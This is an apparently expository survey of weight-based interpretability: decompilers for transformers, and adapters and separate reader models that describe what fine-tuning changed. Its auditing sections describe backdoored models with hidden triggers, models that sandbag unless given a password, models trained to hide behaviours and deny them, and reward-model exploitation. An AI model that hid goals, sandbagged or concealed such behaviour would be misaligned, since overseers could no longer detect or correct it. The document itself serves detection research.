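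## From compiled networks to trained ones

The learned decompilers described so far worked on Tracr's compiled networks, whose weights are mostly zeros and whose residual stream has a separate direction for each feature. In trained networks, the weights are dense and features usually share directions.

A two-dimensional residual stream can hold three features if they share its dimensions, for example as the vectors (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, the dot products of the stream with the three vectors are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, so the network recovers the right feature. If the first two features are present together, they interfere, and each reads as 0.5 instead of 1.

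*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) measures how much weights written by language models differ from trained ones. The language models wrote the weights directly, without training, for networks that play the video game Breakout. The comparison network learned the game through PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

| Breakout network | Share of weights set | Median size | Largest |
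|---|---|---|---|
| Written by OpenAI's Astra | 4% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 6% | 30 | 108 |
| Trained with PPO | nearly all | 0.08 | below 9 |

Astra and Opus 5.5 then each translated Astra's network into Python, and the programs matched it in every game state tested. General-purpose language models can therefore decompile some networks without special training. However, both models had the game's rules and source code, and the network was sparse and handwritten. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) studies a stricter setting, in which the language model is given only the weights, as text, and can't run the network.

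### Baker's compressed and "natural" networks

Baker tested learned decompilers on two kinds of network that are closer to trained ones.

Compressed networks, an idea from Lindner and colleagues, keep Tracr's attention and feed-forward weights but halve the number of dimensions in the residual stream. A matrix W expands the stream before each block reads it, and W's transpose compresses the block's output. Gradient descent adjusts only W. Baker then multiplied W into the neighbouring weights, so the result has the format of an ordinary transformer.

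He first trained W only to preserve each block's output, and the compressed networks agreed with the originals just 70.5% of the time on average, because W had discarded the directions that hold the final answer. Adding a penalty for wrong answers raised agreement to 97.8%.

"Natural" networks have the same architecture, but all their weights start at random and training adjusts every one. Baker trained a separate meta-model for each kind of network:

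| Subject networks | Number | Symbols right | Programs at least 80% right | Programs entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | about 900,000 | 73.0% | 32.6% | 0.4% |
| Compressed | 150,000 | 66.4% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Natural | 71,000 | 60.2% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Much of the 60.2% that Baker calls impressive may not come from the weights. In his two-line example, placeholders for unused inputs and labels for the results make up four of the ten symbols, and a decompiler could guess many of these symbols from the format alone. Baker compares the three meta-models only with one another, so his results don't show how much better any of them is than such guessing. The steep fall in programs that are at least 80% right suggests that the last meta-model recovered little detail.

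The decline also has several possible causes. The later meta-models had far fewer examples and overfitted badly. Baker thinks they could recognize individual networks by the random variation that training leaves in the weights. To counter this, he added noise with a standard deviation 0.4 times that of the weights and randomly hid 30% of the input. The same treatment had made little difference for compiled networks. He isn't sure whether this variation or something else in the dataset explains the lower accuracy on compressed networks.

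Even the natural networks are unusually orderly, because each block was trained to reproduce the output of the matching Tracr block. The steps of the program therefore happen in the same places as in the compiled network, whereas ordinary training doesn't fix where they happen.

### Atkinson's tests on trained weights

Atkinson used weights from ordinary training but asked easier questions. He trained a meta-model only on image classifiers that each recognized one class, and it named the right class 71.3% of the time. When he tested it on classifiers trained to recognize two classes, its top two guesses included at least one correct class 28.8% of the time and both 1.4% of the time. Random guesses would include at least one 0.4% of the time, so some of what the meta-model learned transferred, but it lost most of its accuracy when the task changed slightly.

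In an experiment that comes closer to recovering a program, Atkinson trained recurrent networks with 5,000 parameters to accept either any string of a's or only strings with an even number of them. A meta-model learned to tell the two kinds apart, and its mean squared error fell from 0.72 after 60,000 networks to 0.08 after 120,000 and 0.008 after 640,000. That is a lot of examples for a choice between two known answers, especially since one could tell them apart by running a network on the single letter "a", which only the first kind should accept.

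As of late 2026, there appears to be no published case of a learned decompiler recovering programs from ordinarily trained networks.

### Finding better training examples

A decompiler for trained networks needs trained networks with known programs. The method behind InterpBench can supply some, but it takes hours per network, and the resulting networks still follow a hand-chosen layout.

iter.ca's *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights* proposes training networks to answer questions according to randomly generated flow charts, then training a "weight oracle" to recover the flow chart from the weights. Flow charts could cover behaviour that is hard to express in RASP. But a network trained only on the answers may reach them in some other way. Suppose a flow chart first asks whether a number is even and then whether it exceeds 10. The network could check these in the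 opposite order, or memorize the answer for each number. The flow chart would then be a correct label for what the network does and a wrong one for how it does it.

The same notes suggest using existing interpretability tools to label ordinary networks. A meta-model trained on those labels would also learn the tools' mistakes, so it would be useful mainly if it were faster than the tools or worked on networks where they fail. Atkinson points out that researchers wouldn't need a meta-model if they already knew the truth about the property they care about, so they have to hope that one trained on artificial cases generalizes to real ones.

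### Decompiling by intervention

In February 2026, Huang and colleagues published a procedure that needs no labelled examples because it works on one network at a time. It handles dense weight matrices by multiplying them together until the rows and columns represent something recognizable.

Suppose a network represents the token a as (2, 1) and b as (1, 1), and an attention head's query and key matrices combine into a matrix M with rows (2, −3) and (−3, 5). None of these numbers means much by itself. The head's score for a pair of tokens is the first token's vector times M times the second's. For a and a, M turns (2, 1) into (1, −1), so the score is 2·1 + 1·(−1) = 1. The same calculation gives 1 for b and b, and 0 for two different tokens. The head therefore selects equal tokens, as the first line of the common-letters program does.

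In a real network, each input vector is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, so a head's scores in the first layer split into four such tables: token with token, token with position, and so on. Later layers also combine the outputs of earlier heads, so the program needs a variable for every path. With four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. Huang and colleagues' formula would give about 6 × 10³² lines for a network with 12 layers of 12 heads, the size of the smallest GPT-2. They avoid writing out the full program by pruning whole groups of lines first and expanding only what is left.

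This translation is exact if linear functions can replace the normalization layers. The procedure then simplifies the program:

1. Put an adjustable gate on each connection, and train the gates to close as many connections as possible while keeping the outputs close to the original network's.
2. Split each feed-forward function into functions of one variable, and try to replace these with known operations, such as keeping only the largest entry.
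3. Replace the tables with named ones, such as "equal tokens" or "previous position". If none fits, look for a sparse table of whole numbers.

These steps are interventions because each one changes the computation and checks whether the network's answers stay the same. Some functions remain unnamed at the end, and a person has to work out what they do from sample inputs and outputs.

One extracted program checks whether brackets are correctly nested, up to four deep. It averages the tokens so far, which gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. If the tokens so far are the marker, two opening brackets and one closing bracket, these shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Subtracting the closing share from the opening share gives 1/4, and dividing that by the marker's share gives the current depth, 1. The program allows another opening bracket while the depth is below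 four. Tracr's selector width also uses the start marker to turn an average into a count, but this network learned the method from training.

### Which networks yield programs

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. Decompilation worked on eight algorithmic tasks, including sorting, counting from one number to another, and copying a list that has no repeats. It failed on three: copying strings with repeats, adding binary numbers, and deciding whether a string has an even number of ones.

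Their main results for these tasks cover 31 networks, including snapshots from partway through training. Decompilation worked for the 13 networks that were at least 90% accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens and failed for the other 18. It failed on one snapshot of a copying network that was 99.9% accurate on familiar lengths but only 81.0% accurate on the longest inputs. It worked on the finished network, which reached 99.1% on the longest inputs.

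The link between handling long inputs and being decompilable is strong but imperfect. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks with different seeds for each of the eight tasks. Of the 80 networks, 56 handled long inputs and 56 could be decompiled into programs, but these were not all the same networks. For one copying task, all ten networks handled long inputs but only seven could be decompiled. For a task that interleaves three majority votes, two could be decompiled although none of the ten handled long inputs.

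When the procedure fails to produce a program, a short one may still exist. On formal languages, it failed for five networks that had perfect accuracy on long inputs, because it couldn't replace their normalization layers with linear ones. One of these networks checks brackets nested up to three deep. The procedure produced programs for the networks that handle depths of two, four and twelve, so it seems unlikely that only depth three has no short program.

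Huang and colleagues also took six networks that were nearly perfect on inputs of familiar lengths but poor beyond them, and asked only for a program that matched on the familiar lengths. Three could then be decompiled. The other three still couldn't, so a network can do a task almost perfectly on familiar inputs without following any short program that this method can find. This is awkward for auditing, because the networks that behave unpredictably on new inputs are the ones an auditor most needs to understand. A failed extraction could still be a warning sign.

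The successful cases could also supply pairs of programs and ordinarily trained weights, which learned decompilers lack. But a meta-model trained on these pairs would learn only from networks that the procedure can already handle, so it may not do any better than the procedure on other networks.

### Making the program readable from the start

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, avoided the problem by restricting training to weights that correspond to a family of readable programs. Gradient descent can't choose directly between discrete options, so they trained with a smooth approximation and made the choices discrete afterwards. They then used fixed rules to convert the network into a Python program that computes exactly the same function. A programmer can inspect this program with an ordinary debugger.

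This gives a stronger guarantee than Huang and colleagues' 90% agreement, but only a developer who adopts the constraints from the start can use it. The constraints also seem to reduce performance, since Lai-Dang, Kang and Son presented their *Adaptive Transformer Programs* (2025) as a way to reconcile performance with interpretability.

### The size problem

Thurnherr and Riesen report that their best decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it reads. At that ratio, a model with one billion parameters would need a decompiler with a trillion, which would take up 2 TB at two bytes per parameter. A training set of 533,000 one-billion-parameter models would take up more than a petabyte. Thurnherr and Riesen conclude that decompiling large transformers will remain impractical unless the ratio falls significantly.

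The ratio may well fall, because some of a decompiler's parameters are presumably needed to learn the programming language, and that number need not grow with the subject network. When Baker cut his meta-model for compressed networks from 377 million parameters to 10 million, its accuracy on new networks stayed about the same. But that accuracy was already low, and Atkinson's meta-model for image classifiers was also about a thousand times larger than the part of the network it read.

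Input length is a separate obstacle. Thurnherr and Riesen's networks take up at most 42 tokens of up to 2,000 numbers each, while a billion weights would fill 500,000 such tokens. According to a similar calculation on iter.ca, the context window of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, would hold only 6.7% of the model's own weights, even with 4,096 weights packed into each token. Packing more weights into each token would make it harder for attention to pick out the relevant ones.

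A decompiler could read the network in parts, but the meaning of a part may depend on the rest of the network. The matrix M from the earlier example selects equal tokens only because a is (2, 1) and b is (1, 1). If they were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same matrix would give scores of 2 for a with a, 5 for b with b and −3 for different tokens. A decompiler reading the head alone couldn't tell these cases apart. It would also need a summary of what earlier layers write to the residual stream, and mistakes in one summary would carry over to later parts. Atkinson says it isn't clear whether large models can be split up without making the explanation too inaccurate.

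A small model could sometimes be studied in place of a large one. Sun and Toneva developed a test of whether two networks solve a task in the same way, which doesn't require first working out how either one solves it. They make variants of each network by altering components that don't matter for the task, then check whether the network's internal activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. On the task of identifying who receives something in a sentence, the test indicated that Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters use the same method. If so, explaining the smaller one would be enough for that task. However, the test requires running both models and already knowing which components matter.

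### Whether there is a short program to find

All these approaches assume that a short program exists. Huang and colleagues consider this unlikely for a language model as a whole, because its training data is so varied and includes grammar and knowledge of the world.

A rough calculation supports them. Thurnherr and Riesen's format allows at most 60 symbols with 32 options each, so a program can hold at most 300 bits. Recording the answers to 1,000 unrelated questions with 100 possible answers each takes about 6,600 bits, so no program in this format could reproduce a network that had memorized them all. A longer program could include the answers as a table, and its instructions for looking them up might still be short. But if most of a language model consists of such tables, a complete program would be too long for anyone to read.

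Parts of a language model may still follow short programs. To copy a list, the program that Huang and colleagues extracted finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and outputs the token after it. Researchers have found attention heads that do this, called induction heads, in real language models. They don't yet know whether many other abilities have similarly short programs.

A network may also have more than one correct explanation. Sun and Toneva cite work by Méloux and colleagues (2025) showing that one mechanism inside a network can fit several high-level algorithms, and that one algorithm can fit several mechanisms. If several programs fit a network equally well, a decompiler trained to output only one would select among them partly based on which kinds of program were common in its training set.

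## Training an adapter that makes a model describe its fine-tuning

A sentence can often describe what fine-tuning changed in a language model, even though fine-tuning probably doesn't add a short program to the model in most cases. Goel and colleagues train a LoRA adapter that makes the fine-tuned model generate that description, a method they call Diff Interpretation Tuning.

### From labelled fine-tunes to an adapter

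The method has three steps:

1. Choose a question q, such as "What topic were you trained on?", and thousands of answers, such as "Harry Potter".
2. For each answer yᵢ, have another language model write conversations that fit it, and fine-tune the base model M on them. This gives a model Mᵢ whose correct answer is known.
3. Add the same adapter A to every Mᵢ, ask the question, and adjust A to make the correct answer more probable. All the other weights stay frozen.

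Written with ⊕ for adding an adapter or a weight difference to a model, the loss is

L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ log P(yᵢₜ | q, earlier tokens of yᵢ; Mᵢ ⊕ A).

The loss is the negative log probability that the model with the adapter gives to each token of the correct answer, summed over the tokens and averaged over the n fine-tunes. Before averaging, a two-token answer adds 0.92 if its tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, but only 0.21 if both have a probability of 0.9.

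The adapter can't do well by memorizing answers, because the same question has thousands of different answers depending on the fine-tune. The information that determines whether the answer is "Harry Potter" or "basketball" has to come from the fine-tune.

The order of the additions makes no difference. For a weight difference δ,

(M ⊕ δ) ⊕ A = (M ⊕ A) ⊕ δ.

M ⊕ A is therefore a meta-model that takes δ as input. Unusually, δ is applied directly to the meta-model's own weights, so no encoder is needed, but an adapter works only for fine-tunes of M.

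### Hidden topics and news headlines

The first test uses the fine-tunes described earlier, which mention a topic only after the right three-digit code. Goel and colleagues trained each one on 270 questions. With the right code, the model learned to copy answers full of references to the topic. When the code was wrong or missing, a penalty kept the model's output probabilities close to the base model's.

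A fine-tune of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, took about 29 seconds of GPU time. All 4,760 (4,660 for training the adapter and 100 for testing) would therefore take about 38 hours and cost $77 at $2 an hour. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for closeness to the true topic:

| Base model | Simply asking | 20 ordinary questions | With the adapter | 20 questions with the right code |
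|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.17 | 2.12 | 4.29 | 4.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.21 | 1.38 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.08 | 1.82 | 4.71 | 4.72 |
| Gemma3-1B | 1.17 | 1.46 | 4.14 | 4.62 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1.12 | 1.55 | 4.82 | 4.62 |

For three of the five models, the adapter did about as well as someone who already knew the code. An agent built on GPT-5.1 did poorly without the code, even with 100 queries to the fine-tuned and original models. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on more examples than it needed. On Qwen3-4B, it scored 3.24 after training on 72 fine-tunes, 4.17 after 291 and 4.73 after 1,165, and improved little after that.

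All the training fine-tunes were rank-1 LoRAs, but the adapter for Qwen3-4B scored at least 4.54 on LoRAs of ranks 2 to 64. On full fine-tunes, the adapter for Gemma3-4B scored 4.58, but the one for Qwen3-4B scored only 2.75.

In the second test, each fine-tune learned from 100 invented news stories about one event, and the adapter had to produce the headline the stories were based on. The stories never contained the headline as a sentence. After training on 8,760 fine-tunes, the adapters scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B, while asking the fine-tuned models without an adapter scored 1.00 on both.

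This result is less impressive than the first because nothing is hidden. Asking the fine-tuned model for a short news story and having another model summarize it scored 3.65 and 4.11. The scoring is also lenient about facts. In one case, officials had diverted library funds to road repairs. The adapter's headline, that officials delayed road repairs because someone had redirected the money, still scored 3 out of 5.

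### Other tasks, and the missing triggers

An adapter trained for one test is nearly useless on the other. On Qwen3-4B, the topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on topics. The scores were this low even though Goel and colleagues had another model convert the answers to the right format. They attribute this to the small, uniform training sets.

Adapters also failed to recover triggers. Goel and colleagues trained new adapters on the hidden-topic fine-tunes to report the three-digit trigger code instead of the topic. For each of the five base models, the adapter got 0 out of 100 right, as expected from guessing among 1,000 codes.

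Goel and colleagues suggest, in an explanation they call partly speculative, that finding a trigger may be harder than finding a behaviour. A program can compare the scrambled (hashed) form of a password with a stored value and print "yes" if they match. Anyone reading the program can see that it sometimes prints "yes", but working out the password from the stored value is very hard. A fine-tuned model may detect its trigger in a way that is similarly hard to reverse. Someone who knew the trigger's format could try all 1,000 possible codes, but the adapter would have to find the right one while answering a single question.

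The good results on topics might depend on the triggers being so uniform. Every training fine-tune has the same trigger sentence with different digits, so the adapter could have learned to imitate the effect of that sentence and name whatever topic comes up, which would fail on any other kind of trigger. Goel and colleagues tested this with fine-tunes triggered by a zero-width space, an invisible character. The adapter scored 4.66 when the character came at the start of the message and 4.58 when it came at a random position.

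This largely answers the simplest form of the objection. But the new fine-tunes had the same kind of behaviour, so the adapter may have learned a general way to bring out a favourite topic, which wouldn't help with a model that, say, writes insecure code.

### More kinds of behaviour

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the method to a wider range of behaviours and to larger models, mainly Llama-3.3-70B. They fine-tuned 682 models in eight categories:

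| Category | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirks | 100 | occasionally adds made-up times |
| Backdoors | 100 | introduces errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Heuristics | 98 | always picks the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | plays down fire risks |
| Harmless roles | 100 | acts as a safety-minded medical expert |
| Obscured harmful behaviour | 56 | encourages unhealthy dependence, with other quirks as distractions |
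| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 28 | answers maths questions correctly only with a password |

After training an adapter in the same way as Goel and colleagues, they added a second stage to reduce invented reports:

1. Apply the adapter to the 10% of models that they had kept out of the first stage, and collect its reports.
2. Have a language model score each report from 1 to 10 against the true behaviour.
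3. Form pairs of a good report, with a score of at least 7, and one that scores at least 2 points lower. Add pairs that contrast the true description with descriptions of unrelated behaviours.
4. Train the adapter to make the better report in each pair more probable relative to the worse one, using direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method for learning from such comparisons.

The first stage trains the adapter only on correct reports. The second stage also penalizes plausible wrong ones, and it improved accuracy on both the training categories and unfamiliar models.

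Adapters did much better on larger base models. With the first stage alone, they correctly described the behaviour of new models from the training categories 37.7% of the time on Qwen3-0.6B and 77.3% on Qwen3-14B. Training on more categories also helped. On Qwen3-14B, going from one category to seven raised the rate on these new models from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, a collection of 56 models made for testing auditing methods, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five and then levelled off.

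### Models made for other studies

The AuditBench models have 14 concerning behaviours between them, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests, and were further trained not to admit them. Shenoy and colleagues gave an automated investigator access to the Llama adapter. The investigator had ten guesses per model and succeeded if at least one was correct. It found the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter, a modest but useful gain over the 53% it achieved with the next-best tool. With the best competing tool that uses a model's internals, it achieved 44%.

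Following an earlier attack, Shenoy and colleagues built nine other models that answer harmful requests written in a cipher and otherwise behave normally. A summarizing model used the adapter's reports to make five guesses about each one. At least one guess was right in 57.8% of attempts, but no guess mentioned the cipher. In one successful example, the right guess was that the model follows instructions regardless of whether they are ethical or legal. Another of the five was that the model plays down medical emergencies, which Shenoy and colleagues recognize as a claim the adapter often makes up.

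Another test used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. With the adapter, the model described 16 of its 52 known behaviours, compared with 2 without it. It never stated their shared aim, which was to get high scores.

The last test used two sandbagging models from an auditing game run by the UK AI Security Institute, where ten detection methods had failed to reliably identify them. With the adapter, 33.0% of the models' responses claimed some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. The details were usually wrong and copied from the adapter's training examples, such as answering questions about current events incorrectly unless the user gives a password.

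### Invented reports

Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge a high rate of false reports even after the second stage. When a model has none of the behaviours from the adapter's training, the adapter tends to make it report one anyway. This is especially common with the original base model.

As with backdoor alarms, a single report is weak evidence when the behaviour is rare. The two sandbagging models are about twice as likely as the comparison models to produce a report of sandbagging, so if one model in a hundred sandbags, such a report raises the probability that a model is sandbagging from 1% to about 2%. Asking more questions adds less evidence than independent tests would, because a model's answers to similar questions are likely to share the same mistake.

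The mix of training examples also affects what the adapter reports. Including the harmless roles lowered its average success rate on AuditBench's misaligned models from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues think that training on so many harmless models made the adapter less likely to report harm. Auditors therefore have to choose the mix without knowing how common harmful behaviour is among the models they will check.

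### Changes that nobody trained for

In these experiments, the researchers chose each behaviour before training it into a model. Developers also worry about side effects of fine-tuning, such as a customer-service model becoming more willing to help with fraud. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) trained adapters to report such side effects, using 213 fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B from Hugging Face.

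Nobody had recorded how these models' safety had changed, so Yoshida and colleagues measured it. They gave each fine-tune and its base model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, and a language model scored every response from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The label for each category is the change in average score from the base model to the fine-tune. If a base model averages 1.5 on fraud and its fine-tune averages 1.9, the change is +0.4, which counts as "slightly riskier". Changes smaller than 0.08 count as "largely unchanged", and changes of at least 0.6 count as "substantially" safer or riskier.

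They also redesigned the adapter. For an input x, a layer with base weights W₀ and a fine-tuning update that outputs Δh normally gives W₀x + Δh, and an ordinary adapter adds a term BAx that depends only on x. In the new design, the layer outputs

W₀x + B[A₁N(W₀x); A₂N(Δh)],

where N rescales its input and the semicolon joins two short vectors into one. The adapter thus receives the effect of fine-tuning separately from the base model's output.

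The table shows how often each method correctly identified a change as safer, riskier or neither. The probe is a simple classifier that takes the fine-tuned model's activations as input. Each cell gives the result for Qwen3-14B, then Gemma3-12B.

| Method | New models, familiar categories | Familiar models, new categories | New models, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 64.6%, 53.7% | 43.7%, 45.0% | 48.4%, 51.0% |
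| Probe | 66.4%, 50.9% | 64.8%, 64.7% | 45.0%, 47.1% |
| Ordinary adapter | 71.6%, 52.7% | 62.1%, 60.9% | 47.0%, 43.6% |
| Redesigned adapter | 72.6%, 60.6% | 66.9%, 61.2% | 56.3%, 51.9% |

The results look best in the middle column, but an adapter could do well there by recognizing a model from training and assuming that its safety changed in the same direction everywhere. The last column is the hardest test, and the ordinary adapter does worse there than always giving the most common label. The redesigned adapter clearly beats that baseline only on Qwen3-14B. Yoshida and colleagues kept all of a publisher's models in the same split. This is good practice, but it leaves only about 20 test models across the two families.

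They accept that classification alone doesn't show that the adapter has a clear practical advantage over the probe. But an adapter can also make the model describe the change. On this task, both adapter designs scored much higher than the fine-tuned models without an adapter, and the redesigned adapter scored highest in every case. A language model gave these scores by comparing the descriptions with reports it had written itself.

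### Weights or activations

The adapter works only while the fine-tuned model runs, so it may respond more to the model's activations (the values computed while processing an input) than to its weights. Goel and colleagues leave this question open.

The later experiments suggest that the information comes from the model's activations. On Qwen3-14B, Shenoy and colleagues replaced the adapter with a single fixed vector added to the activations at one layer, which more than doubled the rate of correct reports compared with no adapter. The same vector is used for every fine-tune and holds no information about any one of them, so that information must come from the fine-tuned model's own computation. In a model fine-tuned to add warnings about protective gear, they also found words related to this quirk in the middle layers without any adapter. The signal faded before the final layers, but a small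 adapter kept it strong enough to reach the output.

Yoshida and colleagues took pairs of fine-tuned models, one safer and one riskier, asked both the same question, and copied individual activations from one to the other. Copying the outputs of the base weights in late feed-forward layers changed the answer most. Those weights are identical in both models, so their outputs can differ only because their inputs already differ.

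An adapter can make a model report behaviours that aren't in the weight difference. Shenoy and colleagues took two AuditBench models as base models and trained an adapter for each on further fine-tunes. They then applied each adapter to its base model, where the weight difference is zero. The models still named their hidden behaviours in 8% and 10% of responses, compared with 22% and 26% when fine-tuning had added the same behaviours after the adapter's training.

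Unlike readers that never run the fine-tuned model, these adapters are therefore closer to a way of questioning the model than to an encoder of its weights. This may also help explain the missing triggers. A favourite topic can be active in the model while it answers a question about itself, but there is little reason for the code to be active too.

### Whether the tests need access to the model

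Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, criticized a related group of methods, in which one language model describes another's activations. They call information privileged if it can be found by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting the model. In a typical test, the describing model receives the activations for a text about the United States and must name the country's currency. But a language model given the text itself can answer "dollar" from its own knowledge, without the activations.

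Li and colleagues compared two such methods with a model that received only the text and the question. On Llama-3.1-8B, the methods averaged 64% and 38%, while the text-only model scored 64%. On Ministral-8B, they averaged 61% and 27%, while the text-only model scored 68%. In another test, Li and colleagues made the describing model's knowledge differ from the other model's, and its descriptions often reflected its own knowledge.

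Goel and colleagues reply that their tests avoid this problem because any information about a weight difference is privileged by construction. They are right as far as the shortcut that Li and colleagues found is concerned. All 100 test models receive the same question, so its text can't reveal which topic is correct.

The reply is too strong if "privileged" also means unavailable through prompting. Asking the fine-tuned model for a story can recover most headlines, and including the right code in the prompt can recover most topics, though the adapter doesn't need the code. Invented reports are also a version of Li and colleagues' second problem, because they reflect what the adapter learned from other models.

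Whether these reports count as introspection depends on the definition. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues limit the term to reports of facts about a model that nobody could derive from its training data. A hidden topic doesn't qualify, since anyone could find it by reading the fine-tuning conversations, and Shenoy and colleagues don't claim to meet this definition. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel add the requirement that the model represent its own internal states as such. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever they grow too large could be accurate without meeting this requirement. An auditor who lacks the training data can use a correct report whether or not it counts as introspection, but still has to check that it is correct.

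## Training a separate language model to read weight changes

A LoRAcle is a separate language model that takes a fine-tune's weight difference as part of its input and answers questions about it. Unlike a self-describing adapter, it never runs the fine-tuned model. *LoRAcles* describes readers for Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B. The project has also released several readers on Hugging Face, and most of the figures below come from their model cards, the short documentation published with each one. These cards are less reliable than a paper and may describe different versions from those in *LoRAcles*.

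### Documents instead of behaviour labels

The training pipeline has five steps:

1. Take a small set of documents from ordinary pretraining text. In the published *LoRAcles* training data, a set has between 1 and 22 documents.
2. Train a LoRA on them.
3. Have a language model write questions and answers about the documents.
4. Convert the LoRA's weight change into vectors called direction tokens, and give these to the reader together with a question.
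5. Train the reader to make the correct answer more probable.

One LoRA in the training data was trained on a web page about living with asthma. It is paired with a brief question about what the model was trained to know or do, and the answer mentions inhaler technique and mopping floors instead of sweeping them. The answers to other questions are short phrases, lists, yes or no, or specific details.

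Goel and colleagues had to choose a behaviour for each fine-tune and generate conversations that showed it. Here the documents supply the answers, and the paper reports training on up to 100,000 LoRAs. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) addresses the shortage of labelled fine-tunes differently, by training self-describing adapters partly on averages of two fine-tunes' weights. The correct answer for each average is a description of both behaviours. Without these averages, an adapter memorized its training models within 300 steps.

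LoRAcle labels describe the documents, which is a drawback because the documents may contain more than the LoRA learned. A short training run could teach the LoRA that the topic is asthma but not the advice about mopping. The reader is still trained to produce that advice, and if the weights don't contain it, the reader can only guess what a page about asthma would say. This may be one reason LoRAcles invent details. Some questions make guessing easier. For example, the question of which charging technology Korea has developed for electric vehicles reveals the topic, and a language model may already know the answer.

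### Direction tokens

The model card *LoRAcle* gives the full procedure for training a model to read fine-tunes of Qwen3-Coder-30B. This 30-billion-parameter base model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has 128 alternative feed-forward blocks and uses eight of them for each token. The reader is a copy of the same base model with its own LoRA, and training changes only that LoRA.

The procedure takes directions from a singular value decomposition of each update, which, as in W2T, removes the ambiguity between B and A. It keeps the 16 strongest input directions for each of the five kinds of matrix that read from the residual stream, and the 16 strongest output directions for each of the two kinds that write to it. With 48 layers, that makes 16 × 7 × 48 = 5,376 vectors. They all belong to the base model's residual stream, so the reader can probably interpret many of them as the fine-tuned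 model would, but it could not interpret directions from another base model.

The reader's prompt contains one placeholder for each direction. After an early layer, the code adds the direction to the placeholder's vector h:

h ← h + ‖h‖ · v̂,

where v̂ is the direction scaled to length 1. The reader can then attend to the placeholders as it does to words.

This format discards the strength of each component because it scales every direction to the same length, although the order of the directions still shows which components are stronger. It also discards the sign of the update, because the input directions come from ΔWᵀΔW, which is the same for ΔW and −ΔW. In the earlier rank-1 example, the update with rows (−12, 9) and (−16, 12) has the input direction (−0.8, 0.6), and so does its negative. The output directions don't preserve the sign either. This reader would therefore describe adding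 an adapter to produce a behaviour in the same way as subtracting it to suppress that behaviour.

### The test on 181 held-out fine-tunes

The 30-billion-parameter reader learned from about 13,400 fine-tunes. The card lists its loss on the answers for 181 other fine-tunes. The last column converts each loss into a typical (geometric mean) probability.

| Directions given to the reader | Loss per token | Probability of the correct token |
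|---|---|---|
| From the right fine-tune | 1.80 | 17% |
| Random | 2.49 | 8% |
| From another fine-tune | 2.68 | 7% |

The reader clearly uses its input. The card's headline figure is the gap of 0.87 between the right fine-tune and another one, but this overstates what the weights add, because the wrong directions push the reader toward wrong answers. Random directions are a better baseline, and compared with them, the right directions double the probability of each correct token.

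Much of that could come from the topic alone, since knowing that an answer is about asthma makes "inhaler" more probable. According to the card, the reader recovers topics reliably but can attach the wrong name to an event. The card includes no accuracy score for the reader's free-form answers.

### Results on AuditBench

Auditors care more about behaviour than about topics, so the 56 AuditBench models with hidden behaviours are a more relevant test. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) implanted these behaviours by training some models on synthetic documents and others on transcripts of conversations.

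*LoRAcles* reports the best results so far on this benchmark. The Hugging Face user ceselder (2026), in *blessed_run_2*, describes a reader of Qwen3-14B fine-tunes that answered six times for each model. At least one answer was right for 78.6% of the models, and 56.0% of all answers were right. For another reader, ceselder reports 48.2% and 13.1% in *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*. The percentage of all answers that were right is the more useful measure, because an auditor wouldn't know which of the six answers to believe.

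The 78.6% is probably too high. ceselder chose this version of the reader because it did well on the same tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the answers in both the final stage of training and the evaluation, so the reader may have learned what that grader accepts. ceselder reports that looser descriptions of the behaviours in the answer key raise scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5. The 78.6% is not directly comparable with the 59% that Shenoy and colleagues' investigator achieved, because the 59% came from ten guesses per model and a different base model.

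Training on documents may also achieve less on its own than the method's description suggests. *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras* covers readers trained on 2,500 to 25,000 LoRAs without the later stages of training. The best of them got 9.8% of its AuditBench answers right. The reader that got 56.0% right had further supervised training and then reinforcement learning on a pool of 473 prompts. The readers may differ in other ways, but these later stages probably account for much of the improvement, and they presumably require examples with known answers.

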